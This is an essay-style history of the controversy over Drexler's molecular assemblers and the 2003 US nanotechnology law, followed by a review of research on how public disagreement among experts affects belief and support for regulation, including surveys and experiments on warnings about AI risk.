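His description of scientific opinion was probably too strong. The industry newsletter TNT Weekly, no ally of Drexler's, had been in contact with a number of scientists. Its impression, which the Foresight Institute reprinted, was that most were very sceptical, few dismissed the idea outright, and most knew the subject only superficially. This was an informal impression, not a survey, but if it is right, many scientists had not studied Drexler's proposal closely enough for their doubts to count as a technical judgement.

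Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied how the dispute came to look like a contest between two men. Drexler and Smalley both used Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine that printed their letters, to do boundary work. Kaplan and Radin found that writers and editors at this magazine and others like it also used Drexler and Smalley, attracting readers by turning a complicated set of uncertainties about what nanotechnology could do into two opposed positions. They call such publications "para-scientific" media because they depend on close ties to formal scientific journals but address a wider audience.

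The format of the magazine's feature makes this plausible. Baum presented it as a case "for and against" molecular assemblers, which left no room for intermediate views such as those of Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, so anyone who read only the two letter-writers would not have learned of them.

Drexler told the journalist Howard Lovy how he thought the press had muddled the argument, in an interview for NanoBot's *Spending power* (2003). Critics who disliked the technology's long-term consequences would call it impossible. Supporters would reply that it was possible, and reporters would take them to mean that it was imminent. Critics would then call it hype because it was not imminent, although, by Drexler's account, nobody had claimed it was. The confusion he described between possibility and timing was real, but he was a little generous to his own side, since an advocacy group had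 called a working fabricator plausible within a decade.

Kaplan and Radin also argue that the polarised controversy influenced policy and research agendas. Chemical & Engineering News published the letters on 1 December 2003, after Congress had finished voting on its nanotechnology law on 20 November, which limits how much they could have influenced policy in Washington. If the dispute affected the law's wording, it did so through Smalley's 2001 article, earlier press coverage or private conversations.

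### Revolutionary and familiar

Some of the claims that attracted money for nanotechnology's supporters also attracted fear. The philosopher Sparrow collected statements by enthusiasts and found that they called nanotechnology revolutionary when promising benefits and familiar when discussing risk. The report that launched the American initiative promised "the Next Industrial Revolution" and said that nanotechnology would change almost every manufactured object. When discussing danger, enthusiasts pointed out that car tyres had contained nanoscale carbon for decades and that Roman glassmakers had used metal nanoparticles in the fourth century.

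Sparrow's examples also include Smalley. In written testimony to Congress, Smalley approvingly quoted a prediction that nanotechnology would affect health, wealth and living standards at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and synthetic polymers combined. People could therefore reject assemblers and still make large promises about nanotechnology.

Sparrow found a similar tension in enthusiasts' claims about control. They called the technology inevitable when someone proposed to regulate it, and precarious when they wanted research funding or friendlier laws. Enthusiasts often tried to reconcile the two claims by saying somebody would certainly develop nanotechnology, but their own country might miss the profits. Sparrow doubted that this resolved the tension, because each country's decisions help determine what happens globally.

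These contradictions arise partly because Sparrow put many people's statements side by side. He acknowledged that most contributors made only one claim from each pair, and that a careful writer could reconcile the two. For example, a material might be familiar today and lead to revolutionary products in thirty years. He did not count how often each claim appeared, and he openly favoured more caution about nanotechnology. He also noted that critics reversed the pattern, stressing the revolution when they wanted people to worry. His examples still show why Drexler was so awkward for the field. Drexler used the same revolutionary language as its official brochures, but he applied it to the dangers as well.

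### The study that Congress asked for

On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, suggested that the technical community carry out a feasibility study, according to a committee summary. Drexler's side was therefore asking for a test of its own claims. Three weeks later the committee agreed by voice vote to an amendment from Representative David Wu requiring a feasibility study. It also accepted an amendment from Representative Brad Sherman for a separate safety study. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *H.R. 766 Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

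In November both chambers agreed on a different bill, and President Bush signed it on 3 December as the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The law authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies over four years. It also changed the feasibility study from the version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

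| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the feasibility study | "Study on molecular manufacturing" | "Study on molecular self-assembly" |
| Subject | Feasibility of making materials and devices at the molecular scale | Feasibility of molecular self-assembly for making them |
| Required contents | State of the technology, main barriers, relevant research, and a consensus on feasibility if possible | None specified |
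| If the answer is yes | A timeframe for commercial use and a research agenda | Nothing further |
| Subjects of the safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, the spread of molecular manufacturing, and others | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and others |
| Time limit | Three years for feasibility, six for safety | Both in a review due by 10 June 2005 |

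The sentence that defines the subject differs only in the added words "molecular self-assembly for". In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure, as water molecules do when water freezes. Manufacturers already used it, so the answer to the new question was already known. TNT Weekly compared the study to one on whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

The safety study kept its references to self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress told the programme to consider the ethics of using nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Congress was therefore willing to fund study of the consequences of machines that nobody had built, but it had dropped the request to find out whether molecular manufacturing was possible. This is close to the "if and then" habit that Nordmann criticised.

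### Whether lobbying changed the wording

Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance. The New Atlantis, a journal that wanted Congress to restore the original study, reported that an Alliance official had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have it removed. Modzelewski ridiculed the accusation as "an elaborate fantasy" about a "devious cabal".

The Alliance's own statements make it fairly certain that it objected to the House's feasibility study and was glad to see it dropped. Nathan Tinker, its executive vice president, told a columnist that Alliance leaders had described the study to McCain's staff as a troublesome section of the bill, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business’s image; is this the best of all futures?*. The New Atlantis may have been referring to the same admission, in which case the two reports count as one piece of evidence.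 But the Alliance's newsletter, which NanoBot quoted in November 2003, also noted with evident pleasure that the final bill contained no "elaborate feasibility study of Drexler style molecular manufacturing".

It is harder to show that the objection caused the change. The bill that the U.S. Senate's commerce committee approved in September included no feasibility study. The American Institute of Physics noted at the time that the House bill had studies where the Senate bill had two new research centres. Even without lobbying, negotiators might have given the House a study in name and narrowed it to satisfy the Senate. A Senate draft dated 30 October already contained the new wording, according to NanoBot's *Why won't we take that one small step?* (2003), so the change was not quite a last-minute trick.

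Even so, McCain was one of five senators behind an amendment to the bill in the Congressional Record, so the Alliance had complained to an office that could influence the bill. *TNT Weekly* first assumed that a politician had confused self-assembly with assemblers, but a week later it said that people in a position to know had persuaded it that the choice was deliberate (*TNT Weekly* 2003, reproduced by the Foresight Institute). Lobbying probably contributed to the change, although nobody has publicly identified who wrote the three words.

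The change cost the Alliance some credibility with people who had no particular loyalty to Drexler. TNT Weekly called the result a farce, and Lovy wondered why Congress seemed afraid to ask a question. If assemblers were obviously impossible, an independent review would have been a cheap way to show it. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that all the external advice and studies in the House bill would cost about $700,000 a year on average, less than a thousandth of the research spending the bill authorised.

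The Alliance had a reason to object even to a study that it expected to support its position. A federal inquiry can make an idea look respectable before reaching any conclusion, and newspapers could have spent three years reporting that the government was investigating grey goo. This worry about publicity is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether Drexler was right.

The New Atlantis went further and argued that Congress was spending billions only because its members believed in Drexler's vision. It quoted Representative Michael Burgess, who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". A couple of speeches are weak evidence of what hundreds of legislators believed, and the House committee's own examples were mostly chips, sensors and medicines. Still, Burgess's remark suggests that at least one supporter of the funding had been listening to Drexler, whom the industry wanted to disown.

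### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, took on the narrowed question. Its committee held a workshop in Washington in February 2005, the same week that the NanoBusiness Alliance brought executives to lobby Congress (Keiper, 2005, *Nano Does D.C*). The law professor Glenn Reynolds, an ally of Drexler's, had hoped that whoever did the study would interpret the wording broadly, and the committee did.

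The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) answered the official question, whether self-assembly was feasible, in about a page. Self-assembly was certainly feasible, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider whether people could build systems that manufacture complicated products with molecular precision, which was much closer to what the House had wanted to know.

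Simple self-assembly cannot do this alone, because it has no way to correct mistakes. If each step goes wrong with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If one step in a million goes wrong and each part takes one step, an object with a million parts has about a 37 per cent chance of being built without error. With ten million parts, the chance falls to about one in 22,000, so a manufacturer would have to discard almost every object.

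The committee pointed out that factories and living cells both get around this problem, for instance by sorting out bad components before using them, and it did not present the problem as an objection to molecular manufacturing in general. Suppose a manufacturer builds the ten million parts into 1,000 modules of 10,000 parts each, with the same error rate per step as before. About 99 per cent of the modules will be right. If an inspection catches all the bad ones, and joining the good modules takes another 1,000 steps, the finished object will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The difficult part is now the inspection, which has to find a single misplaced part among 10,000 without damaging the rest.

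The committee said that the technical arguments for Drexler's own designs "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", a considerable concession to someone whom the industry had been calling a science fiction writer. Its review cited *Nanosystems* repeatedly but did not endorse the designs. To make large objects, such a system would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost no wasted energy. Drexler had argued that it could, but many of the underlying ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory, and a calculation that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it.

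The committee placed Drexler's work outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build more or less immediately. It compared him to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 published an analysis of space travel by rocket, and to present-day designers of "space elevators", which would depend on carbon nanotube materials that do not exist. The comparison leaves the outcome open, since people did later travel into space by rocket but nobody has built a space elevator.

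The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It thought that the evidence did not support a confident estimate, which is different from saying that the systems are unlikely to work. It also reported that most researchers in the field considered it too early to predict what such systems could do.

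The committee was more willing to extrapolate about printing computer chips. Factories were then working at 90 nanometres. If the smallest feature kept halving every five years, it would reach the scale of atoms, about 0.35 nanometres, after eight halvings, or about 40 years. The committee warned that today's silicon transistors would stop working well before that, and that the industry might then lose its reason to keep shrinking features. But it saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter atom by atom, which researchers had already done slowly in a few experiments.

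The committee favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. It suggested that the relevant scientists agree on a few basic experimental steps, along with proof-of-principle studies that would be immediately useful. It did not propose a budget or a crash programme to build an assembler. This seems the right advice, because so little had been tested that chemists and engineers could learn more from an experiment on one reaction than from further argument.

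### Drexler gives up the runaway scenario

Two years before the review appeared, Drexler had changed his position on grey goo. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, published *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) in the journal Nanotechnology. They argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-moving machines that copy themselves. A factory could be a fixed device that depends on people for its special chemicals and cannot move around, feed on natural materials or evolve.

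Such a factory could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially without any machine that might escape and consume a forest. Phoenix and Drexler thought that a dangerous free-living replicator would be difficult to build and that few people would have a reason to try. They proposed that governments prohibit anything resembling one. They were more worried about ordinary weapons made in molecular factories, which would be easier to make and more attractive to armies.

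In *The Stealth Threat*, an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Drexler said that shrinking a manufacturing machine's parts from centimetres to nanometres would let them move about 10 million times as often, raising the machine's throughput by the same factor. A country with factories full of such machines might rearm much faster than its rivals expected.

In the terms of the three-part calculation in the first section, Phoenix and Drexler had lowered their estimate of the chance that molecular manufacturing would lead to grey goo, but had not changed their estimate of the chance that someone would develop molecular manufacturing. People could easily misread this retreat as a claim that assemblers, or at least grey goo, were impossible, but Phoenix and Drexler had said neither. They had also warned of a different catastrophe, an arms race, which the calculation for grey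 goo does not include.

The effect on Drexler's reputation was mixed at best. He had popularised the scenario in 1986, and journalists had linked him to it for years. An honest expert should change his mind publicly when further analysis warrants it, but people who remembered only the grey goo might conclude that Drexler had been wrong about everything. The new position also came too late to influence the Act. If he and his allies had made the distinction as prominently in 2000, Smalley would have had less reason to accuse them of scaring children, although the industry might have disliked talk of weapons just as much as talk of grey goo.

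### Britain turns to nanoparticles

In June 2003, a few weeks after the headlines about Prince Charles, the British government asked its two leading scientific academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, for advice. They published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, in July 2004 and dealt with grey goo mainly in an annex. The academies had seen no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems.

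The academies' verdict was a judgement about engineering and timing. They could conclude that a regulator in 2004 had nothing to inspect without proving that an assembler would break a law of physics. Their verdict sounds like a dismissal, but it is therefore compatible with the more open-sounding one that the National Research Council reached two years later.

The academies were much more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which workers were already handling and consumers were already applying in sunscreen. Smaller particles have more surface area for the same mass, and chemical reactions happen at surfaces. Dividing particles one micrometre across into particles 10 nanometres across multiplies the total surface area by 100. Very small particles may also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. A substance that is harmless as a coarse powder might therefore be harmful as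 nanoparticles, and toxicologists could test for that with existing methods.

Enthusiasts often tried to reassure the public by pointing out that people had always breathed some nanoparticles, from forest fires, sea salt and diesel exhaust. Sparrow thought this a strange reassurance, since some of these particles kill thousands of people a year in modern cities. He added that manufactured particles are more uniform in size and shape than accidental ones and so may behave differently.

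The academies recommended that laboratories and factories treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance. They wanted independent scientists to assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products. They opposed releasing free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. They also asked the government to pay for a dedicated centre to study the particles' effects on health and the environment.

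In its February 2005 response, the government accepted much of the analysis. It agreed to look for gaps in existing regulation and set up a group to co-ordinate research on risks. It declined to create the centre and expected most of the research to compete for existing funds. In 2007 the government's own Council for Science and Technology criticised the slow progress of research on toxicity.

### Whether the question deserved more attention

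Governments were arguably right to focus on the hazards that already existed. In 2004, products containing nanoparticles were already on sale, while researchers had only shown, in a few slow experiments, that a microscope tip could cause some reactions at chosen sites. More than twenty years later, no one has built an assembler. Even a regulator who thought assemblers were possible should have started with products such as sunscreen, which could be tested and whose makers could be regulated.

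This defence is convincing about priorities, but it depends on attention having moved from the speculative danger to the real one, which often did not happen. The British government refused to fund the proposed centre. In Washington, the House committee voted down an amendment to reserve at least 5 per cent of the programme's money for research on societal and ethical implications, which in that bill included environmental concerns. On the bill's figures, that was about $118 million over three years. Under the final Act, the Environmental Protection Agency was to receive about $25 million of the $3.68 billion, less than 1 per cent, although other agencies could also study safety.

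Critics reply that politicians and lobbyists closed a scientific question without examining it. That is true of the statute, but the National Research Council examined the broader question anyway. The House's original wording might not have produced a much better answer. It asked for a timeframe and a research agenda only if the reviewers found molecular manufacturing feasible, so a committee that could not tell would not have had to provide either. With so few experiments to consult, reviewers in 2006 probably could not have reached a firm consensus under either version.

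A better complaint is that, for years before the review, the reputation of molecular manufacturing gave chemists little reason to work on it, so the reviewers had too few experiments to judge it. A modest programme on a few reactions could have begun in the 1990s without taking anything important away from nanoparticle safety. Some public money followed the review, including a British grant to Moriarty in 2008 for experiments on diamond. But the clearest results, in which molecular tools placed carbon on silicon, came from a private company about twenty years after the review.

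For regulators, it was enough to know that assemblers were not coming soon, but research funders had to ask whether inexpensive experiments could reduce the uncertainty. The National Research Council concluded that they could. Treating grey goo as an embarrassment made it easy to decide the funding question, too, on the grounds that assemblers were not coming soon. Congress has not revisited the Act's wording since. Members introduced bills to amend and renew the Act in three later Congresses, but none became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

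## How expert disagreement affects public belief and support for regulation

Smalley feared that talk of self-replicating machines would turn the public against nanotechnology as a whole. This was a guess about how people react when experts argue in public about a disaster. Psychologists and political scientists have tested many such guesses, but mostly on climate change and health, where researchers can already observe the danger.

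People who cannot judge a dispute between experts themselves respond to it in several steps. First they hear, usually from the news, that experts disagree. Then they form an impression of how many experts are on each side and why. They may decide that the question is hard, or that someone is incompetent or has something to sell. Finally, they adjust their belief in the danger, their trust in the experts and their support for action. The effect can weaken between steps. Someone may notice a disagreement without changing their mind about the danger, or become more worried without wanting a new law.

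### Guessing how many experts are on each side

Reporters often cover a dispute by quoting one expert from each side. If 97 per cent of experts agree, this gives the other 3 per cent half the space, which media critics call false balance. Readers can learn almost nothing about the overall split from the two quotations, since a reporter could have found the same pair if experts were evenly divided. An obvious remedy is to print the share of experts on each side next to the quotations.

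Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this remedy under favourable conditions. In three experiments, American participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed and negative reviews, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some of them also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Everyone had the count, and Koehler told participants how he had picked the excerpts, so the excerpts should have made very little difference. Participants who read them were nevertheless worse at telling films that critics agreed were good from films that had divided the critics. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, in samples of about 180 to 280 people. (A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group past about 12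 per cent of the others.)

The excerpts changed the estimated scores only slightly. In the first experiment, the average estimate for the good films was 88.4 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them. But in the third experiment, Koehler also asked whether the critics had generally agreed with one another, and the excerpts lowered the average answer by more than one standard deviation. Some participants may simply have been describing the conflicting opinions in the excerpts.

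Koehler then ran a similar experiment on economics with 393 people. Some of the statements had nearly unanimous support from a panel of economists. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2 per cent disagreed. Others had split the panel, such as a claim about the minimum wage that 38 per cent accepted and 36 per cent rejected. Adding one comment from each side made the near-unanimous economists seem less united, and made participants less likely to think they agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists really were divided. These effects were small, accounting for 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Participants were also slightly more willing to base policy on the panel's view when the supporter's comment came first, averaging 3.25 on a five-point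 scale, against 2.87 when it came second.

Koehler did not establish why this happens. People may fail to discount a quotation a reporter chose because it was unusual, or they may see two camps and assume they are about equal. Stronger reminders of the expert consensus might help. In climate experiments described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, participants gave less weight to climate deniers after reading a statement emphasising the broader consensus.

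When nobody has built a technology, journalists often have no figures on how many experts think it is feasible. When Chemical & Engineering News presented Drexler's case for molecular assemblers and Smalley's case against them, its editors had no survey showing how many chemists agreed with Smalley. The two-sided format might have made either man's position seem more widely held than it was.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A debate between one expert from each group would represent that division fairly well, but the audience would probably not learn that 78 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample is small, and the experts may have changed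 their minds since early 2025, because AI has changed so much.

### Guessing why they disagree

Even with an accurate count of experts on each side, people have to decide whose opinion deserves weight. A news story may offer clues, such as a dissenter's field or employer. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers use these clues. Each participant received 16 short news articles, each quoting a scientist making a claim and another person calling it debatable. The researchers varied whether the dissenter worked in the relevant field and whether they had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills.

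Readers believed the original claim less when the dissenter had expertise in a relevant field. On a scale from 0 to 10, the difference was 0.65 points among 105 students, 0.30 among 110 people recruited online from 22 countries, and 0.46 among 105 Australians recruited online.

The critic's vested interest mostly did not affect belief in the original claim. The students believed the claim somewhat more when the critic had something to gain, but on average the other two groups did not. The researchers asked the last group how far they trusted the critic, and a vested interest lowered that rating by a full point, even though it did not raise the group's average belief in the claim.

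The samples were small, and the claims were obscure and neutral (one concerned birds that fly higher on moonlit nights). Every article included a dissenter, so the experiments cannot measure how much harm the dissent did. But if the result holds for more important subjects, an industry's paid critic may be about as effective as an independent one.

It may be unclear which field is relevant to a speculative technology. Drexler approached assemblers as an engineer and Smalley as a chemist, and boundary work is partly an attempt to convince the audience of whose field is relevant. A similar difficulty arises with AI. Only 21 per cent of the 111 experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Some of the others may have thought about the idea without knowing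 its name, but the figure suggests that a researcher may be an expert on building AI systems and know little about the argument that they are dangerous.

### Disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments and distinguished four kinds of uncertainty: disagreement among experts, gaps in knowledge, numerical error ranges, and the provisional nature of all science. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments about disagreement, which never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect.

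A later analysis that pooled 71 experiments, with 62,895 participants, supports only part of this. Hearing about disagreement made people feel that the subject was more uncertain, by 0.41 standard deviations, but made their attitudes towards it less favourable by only 0.12. The credibility of the scientists or their information fell by 0.08, which could have been chance, so experts who argue in public seem to lose less trust than they might fear. Error ranges also made attitudes slightly less favourable, although this estimate rests on three results. When scientists admitted gaps in their knowledge, their credibility rose slightly, by 0.09.

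Experts can agree that they don't know the answer. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on reports about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Sources tended to be less credible when half of the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. By this standard, the National Research Council handled molecular manufacturing well, since its committee agreed that it could not predict how well such systems would work. However, in another experiment covered by the same review, people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers, rather than the scientists who had done the work, pointed out the uncertainty.

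### From doubt to opposition

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes a survey experiment that varied what 1,000 Americans heard about the level of scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Hearing about even a small dissenting minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that people assume scientists agree almost completely unless told otherwise. If so, telling the public that 90 per cent of scientists support a warning could result in less support for acting on it than not mentioning scientists' opinions at all.

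In a survey reported in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, Ding, Maibach and colleagues found that Americans who think scientists disagree about global warming are less certain that it is happening and less supportive of climate policy. This is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, since people who dislike climate policy have a reason to believe, or at least to tell a pollster, that scientists disagree.

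A better test is to correct people's beliefs about the experts and see what else changes. Researchers did this by telling some of 10,527 people in 27 countries about the scientific consensus on climate change. The message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but it increased belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and worry by about 0.05. It did not directly increase support for public action.

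Some psychologists call the perception of scientific agreement a gateway belief, because they think changing it changes people's own beliefs and then their support for policy. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a 2017 reanalysis of one experiment behind this theory, cites other researchers who found that consensus messages had no effect on support for climate policy. One team found that the message backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans.

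These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aklin and Urpelainen. Perhaps people assume that experts agree until they hear about a dispute, and later reassurance cannot fully undo the effect. Most people have been hearing about the dispute over climate change for decades. If this explanation is right, the first few years of publicity would be especially important for a new technology, but it is only a guess.

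### Technologies that do not exist yet

There is good reason to doubt that findings about climate change apply to assemblers or superintelligence. The dissenters in the climate experiments deny a danger that most experts accept, while those in a feasibility dispute may be the ones raising the alarm. An alarmed minority ought to have a very different effect.

Suppose that nine out of ten equally competent experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 90 per cent and the tenth puts it at zero. The average estimate is 81 per cent, so the case for action is almost as strong as before. Now suppose that nine experts put the chance at one in 10,000 and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is about 1 per cent, a hundred times the majority's figure, and nearly all of it comes from one person. A sensible audience would therefore take a lone alarmist more seriously than a lone sceptic. But this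 assumes that the experts are equally competent, which may not hold in news coverage, because reporters can find someone with a doctorate who expects almost any disaster.

Aklin and Urpelainen found that people overreact to a single sceptic, at least by this measure, but their experiment was not designed to test how people react to a single alarmist.

The topic may also matter. In the pooled experiments, scientific uncertainty reduced credibility for health topics but had no reliable effect for technology. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Disagreement had a small negative effect for climate change but not for the labelling of genetically modified food. Genetically modified food is closer to the present subject than climate change is, but it was already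 on sale. Participants could draw on what they had eaten or on years of news stories, whereas nobody has that sort of experience with mirror bacteria.

### What Americans feared about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is a more direct test, because pollsters asked the public about it while scientists were still arguing about assemblers. In 2004 researchers at North Carolina State University telephoned more than 1,500 people. The Washington Times (2004) reported that 80 per cent were not worried about nanotechnology and about 70 per cent were somewhat or very hopeful. The survey took place four years after Bill Joy's essay, two years after *Prey* and one year after the headlines about Prince Charles.

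The researchers also asked which of five risks it was most important to avoid. According to the Foresight Institute's *US public sensible about nanotechnology*, people answered as follows:

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
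| Uncontrolled spread of self-replicating nanobots | 12% |

Grey goo came last in the poll, chosen by 12 per cent of respondents, while twice as many chose the arms race that worried Drexler. This suggests that fear of nanobots was unlikely to end a research programme. Smalley had been alarmed that so many students believed in nanobots, but people can believe that a machine is possible without worrying much about it. Respondents could pick only one risk, so more than 12 per cent may have believed in nanobots. The poll also cannot show whether publicity about grey goo had an effect, because there was no comparison group that had missed it.

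Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, embedded an experiment in a national survey to test whether different descriptions of nanotechnology would change people's emotions and opinions. The effects were consistent but small. Cobb later ran another survey experiment, on the use of nanotechnology to enhance the human body. NC State reported that hearing about risks as well as benefits increased support among people who already knew of nanotechnology, and slightly reduced it among people who did not. Industries that try to avoid discussion of risks may therefore be making a mistake, at least with an informed audience.

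Balanced information does not always lead people to agree. In an experiment with about 1,800 Americans, people with different cultural outlooks drew different conclusions about nanotechnology from the same facts because they interpreted them in ways that suited their values. This could happen with any unfamiliar technology once people associate it with a political side. A feasibility dispute might then mainly give each side experts to cite, with less effect on average opinion.

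### Warnings about AI

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe often say that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Two included only Americans, and the third also included Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

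The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise could have been due to chance. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such fall. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

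This is fairly good evidence against a simple version of the claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. But people answering a questionnaire can worry about every risk at once, while a legislature has limited time to address them. The experiments do not show whether officials, journalists or charities neglect present harms when they take up extinction. They also tested warnings without a rival expert to contradict them.

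Warnings about the far future may not mobilise people very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages dealt with nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they have a professional interest in learning which messages work, but may also have reason to prefer an answer that suits their existing campaigns.

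The public supports regulation even though experts disagree publicly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) summarises polls in which most Americans favoured regulating AI and concern about its risks seemed to be rising. It also describes a comparison of American voters and AI experts in which both groups favoured regulation, but voters thought that society-wide risks were more likely and would be more serious.

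If expert disagreement about superintelligence affected the public as disagreement about the climate does, support for regulating AI should have been weaker. One explanation is that people have many reasons to want rules for AI. A voter who thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense may still want protection from deepfakes. Supporting "regulation" in general also requires little sacrifice. Support for a costly measure that only makes sense if superintelligence is coming, such as a long pause in development, might depend much more on what experts think.

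*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), based on a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, notes that comparatively little work has examined how people respond to a detailed argument about AI risk, as opposed to a headline. People who attend such a talk are not typical of the public, but they may be the ones who later write to their representatives. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that competing interpretations of AI can matter politically because they create coalitions and demands for policy. Jedlička offers a theory without data, but a small organised group can change a law even when average opinion stays the same.

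### Doubt as a political tool

If a few dissenters can weaken support for regulation, companies that oppose regulation have a reason to seek them out. Tobacco companies did this from the 1950s, when research began to link smoking to cancer. They could make regulation seem premature by persuading officials and the public that the science was unsettled, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described doubt as the company's product. Opponents of rules on acid rain and greenhouse gases later used the same strategy.

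Reporters who want to be fair will ask the other side for comment. This can create false balance, because an industry that keeps a credentialed expert available can get equal coverage even when few scientists agree with that expert. The readers studied by van Antwerpen and colleagues might not have discounted the expert's argument even after noticing that the industry was paying the expert.

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether scepticism about superintelligence could become politicised, meaning that people would express doubt in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. Baum did not take a position on whether the sceptics were right. He thought that most of their scepticism at the time was honest, and he knew of no advertising campaigns like those of the tobacco industry. But he saw three reasons to expect scepticism to become politicised.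 Large companies were developing advanced AI and might want to avoid regulation, there was already plenty of sincere scepticism they could use, and the technology had no precedent, so the uncertainty could last a long time.

The last reason matters most for feasibility disputes in general. The tobacco companies were fighting evidence that grew every year as more smokers died. A technology that does not exist has no victims to count, so it is much easier to deliberately prolong an argument about it.

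Baum also described a motive related more to reputation than to sales. AI researchers made grand predictions in the field's early years and lost funding when those predictions weren't met. For example, the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI after the critical Lighthill report of 1973. Researchers who remembered such episodes might play down superintelligence to avoid disappointing funders again. The nanotechnologists who distanced themselves from Drexler had a similar incentive.

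Baum's evidence about companies was mixed. Executives including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had expressed scepticism about superintelligence, but a survey of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks) found only two that dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum did not consider this completely reassuring, because ExxonMobil's own scientists had confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity campaigns cast doubt on it.

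### The charge that alarm is good for business

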